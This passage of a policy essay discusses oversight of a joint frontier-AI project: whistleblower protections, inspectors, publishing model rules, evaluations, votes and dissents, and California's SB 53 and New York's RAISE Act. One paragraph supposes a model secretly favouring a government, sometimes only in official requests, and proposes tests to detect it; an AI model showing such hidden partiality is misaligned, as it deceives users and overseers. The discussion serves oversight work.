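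American law would give uncertain protection to project employees who report dangers. It covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. Whether existing protections cover dissent channels is also untested. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A provision printed next to the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* prohibits secrecy agreements from barring disclosures to Congress by contractors on intelligence work. A Dutch engineer at an American site would need an equivalent right to speak to the Dutch parliament.

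Much of the conflict with monitoring disappears if the employee does not have to collect evidence. In the batch 41 case, an engineer could tell an inspector to look at the label on requests from partner governments. The inspector already has permission to open the files, so the engineer takes nothing out of the building and the monitoring software has nothing to detect. The meeting could still identify the engineer as the source, unless all relevant staff have the regular private talks that Baker and colleagues suggest.

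Managers could also retaliate by withdrawing a security clearance, which ends a career in secret work. American courts are reluctant to review such decisions. The panel that handles inspectors' clearances could hear these cases too.

A dishonest employee could abuse the channel for reporting to inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they feared an imminent disaster, and accepts that a saboteur might use this power to slow the project. Requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour limits the damage. A false report to an inspector does less harm, because the project can keep working while the inspector investigates.

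### What the public could have

A project could publish quite a lot without helping anyone to copy its model:

| Document | What the public learns | What a spy gains | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules the model is meant to follow | Whether its answers break them | Very little | None needed for most rules |
| Evaluation results | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | How far ahead the project is | Give dangerous abilities in broad bands |
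| Incident reports | How often things go wrong, and whether repairs follow | Details of attacks that worked | Publish after repair, with a latest date |
| Voting records | Which governments approved a release | Disagreements to exploit | Publish the result at once and each vote some months later |
| Inspectors' verdicts and dissents | Whether the project kept its promises, and how sure the inspectors are | Perhaps a sign of weak security | Delay only verdicts on security |

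Publishing the rules for the model's behaviour probably gives the public the most oversight for the least security risk. If the rules forbid the model to favour any government, a journalist in a small member state can, without a security clearance, ask it about a trade dispute, compare its answers with those given to a user in the host state, and complain if they differ. This test would miss a loyalty that appears only in official requests, so the ministries that use the model should run it too.

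Dissents matter because a verdict alone can hide a close argument. Suppose six inspectors vote four to two that the model complied. Publishing the count reveals less than three bits of information, since only seven splits are possible, but legislators would then know to ask what worried the two dissenters. If the reasons must stay secret for a while, the inspectors could publish a hash of the written dissent immediately and the text later. Nobody could then rewrite the dissent or deny that it existed. Rockefeller's sealed letter served a similar purpose, though the public did not know the letter existed.

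### What current laws require

Two American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish some of this information. Both apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published |
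| Serious incidents | Reported to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reported to the state within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No comparable scheme of its own |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, more for later ones |

California requires developers to explain in a framework how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, including from their own staff. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments in a report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

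The public learns much less about what happens inside a company. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Incident reports are confidential too, though the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. Theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy could copy a frontier model without triggering a duty to report it. Neither law requires a developer to publish who voted for a release or whether an inspector disagreed. SB 53's whistleblower rules also use the phrase "specific and substantial danger", which raises the same problem of proof that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

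A joint project might escape even these duties. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and a project under a treaty could have immunity from state law. The project's founders would have to write the publication duties into the treaty and give each member's legislature the right to demand any overdue document.
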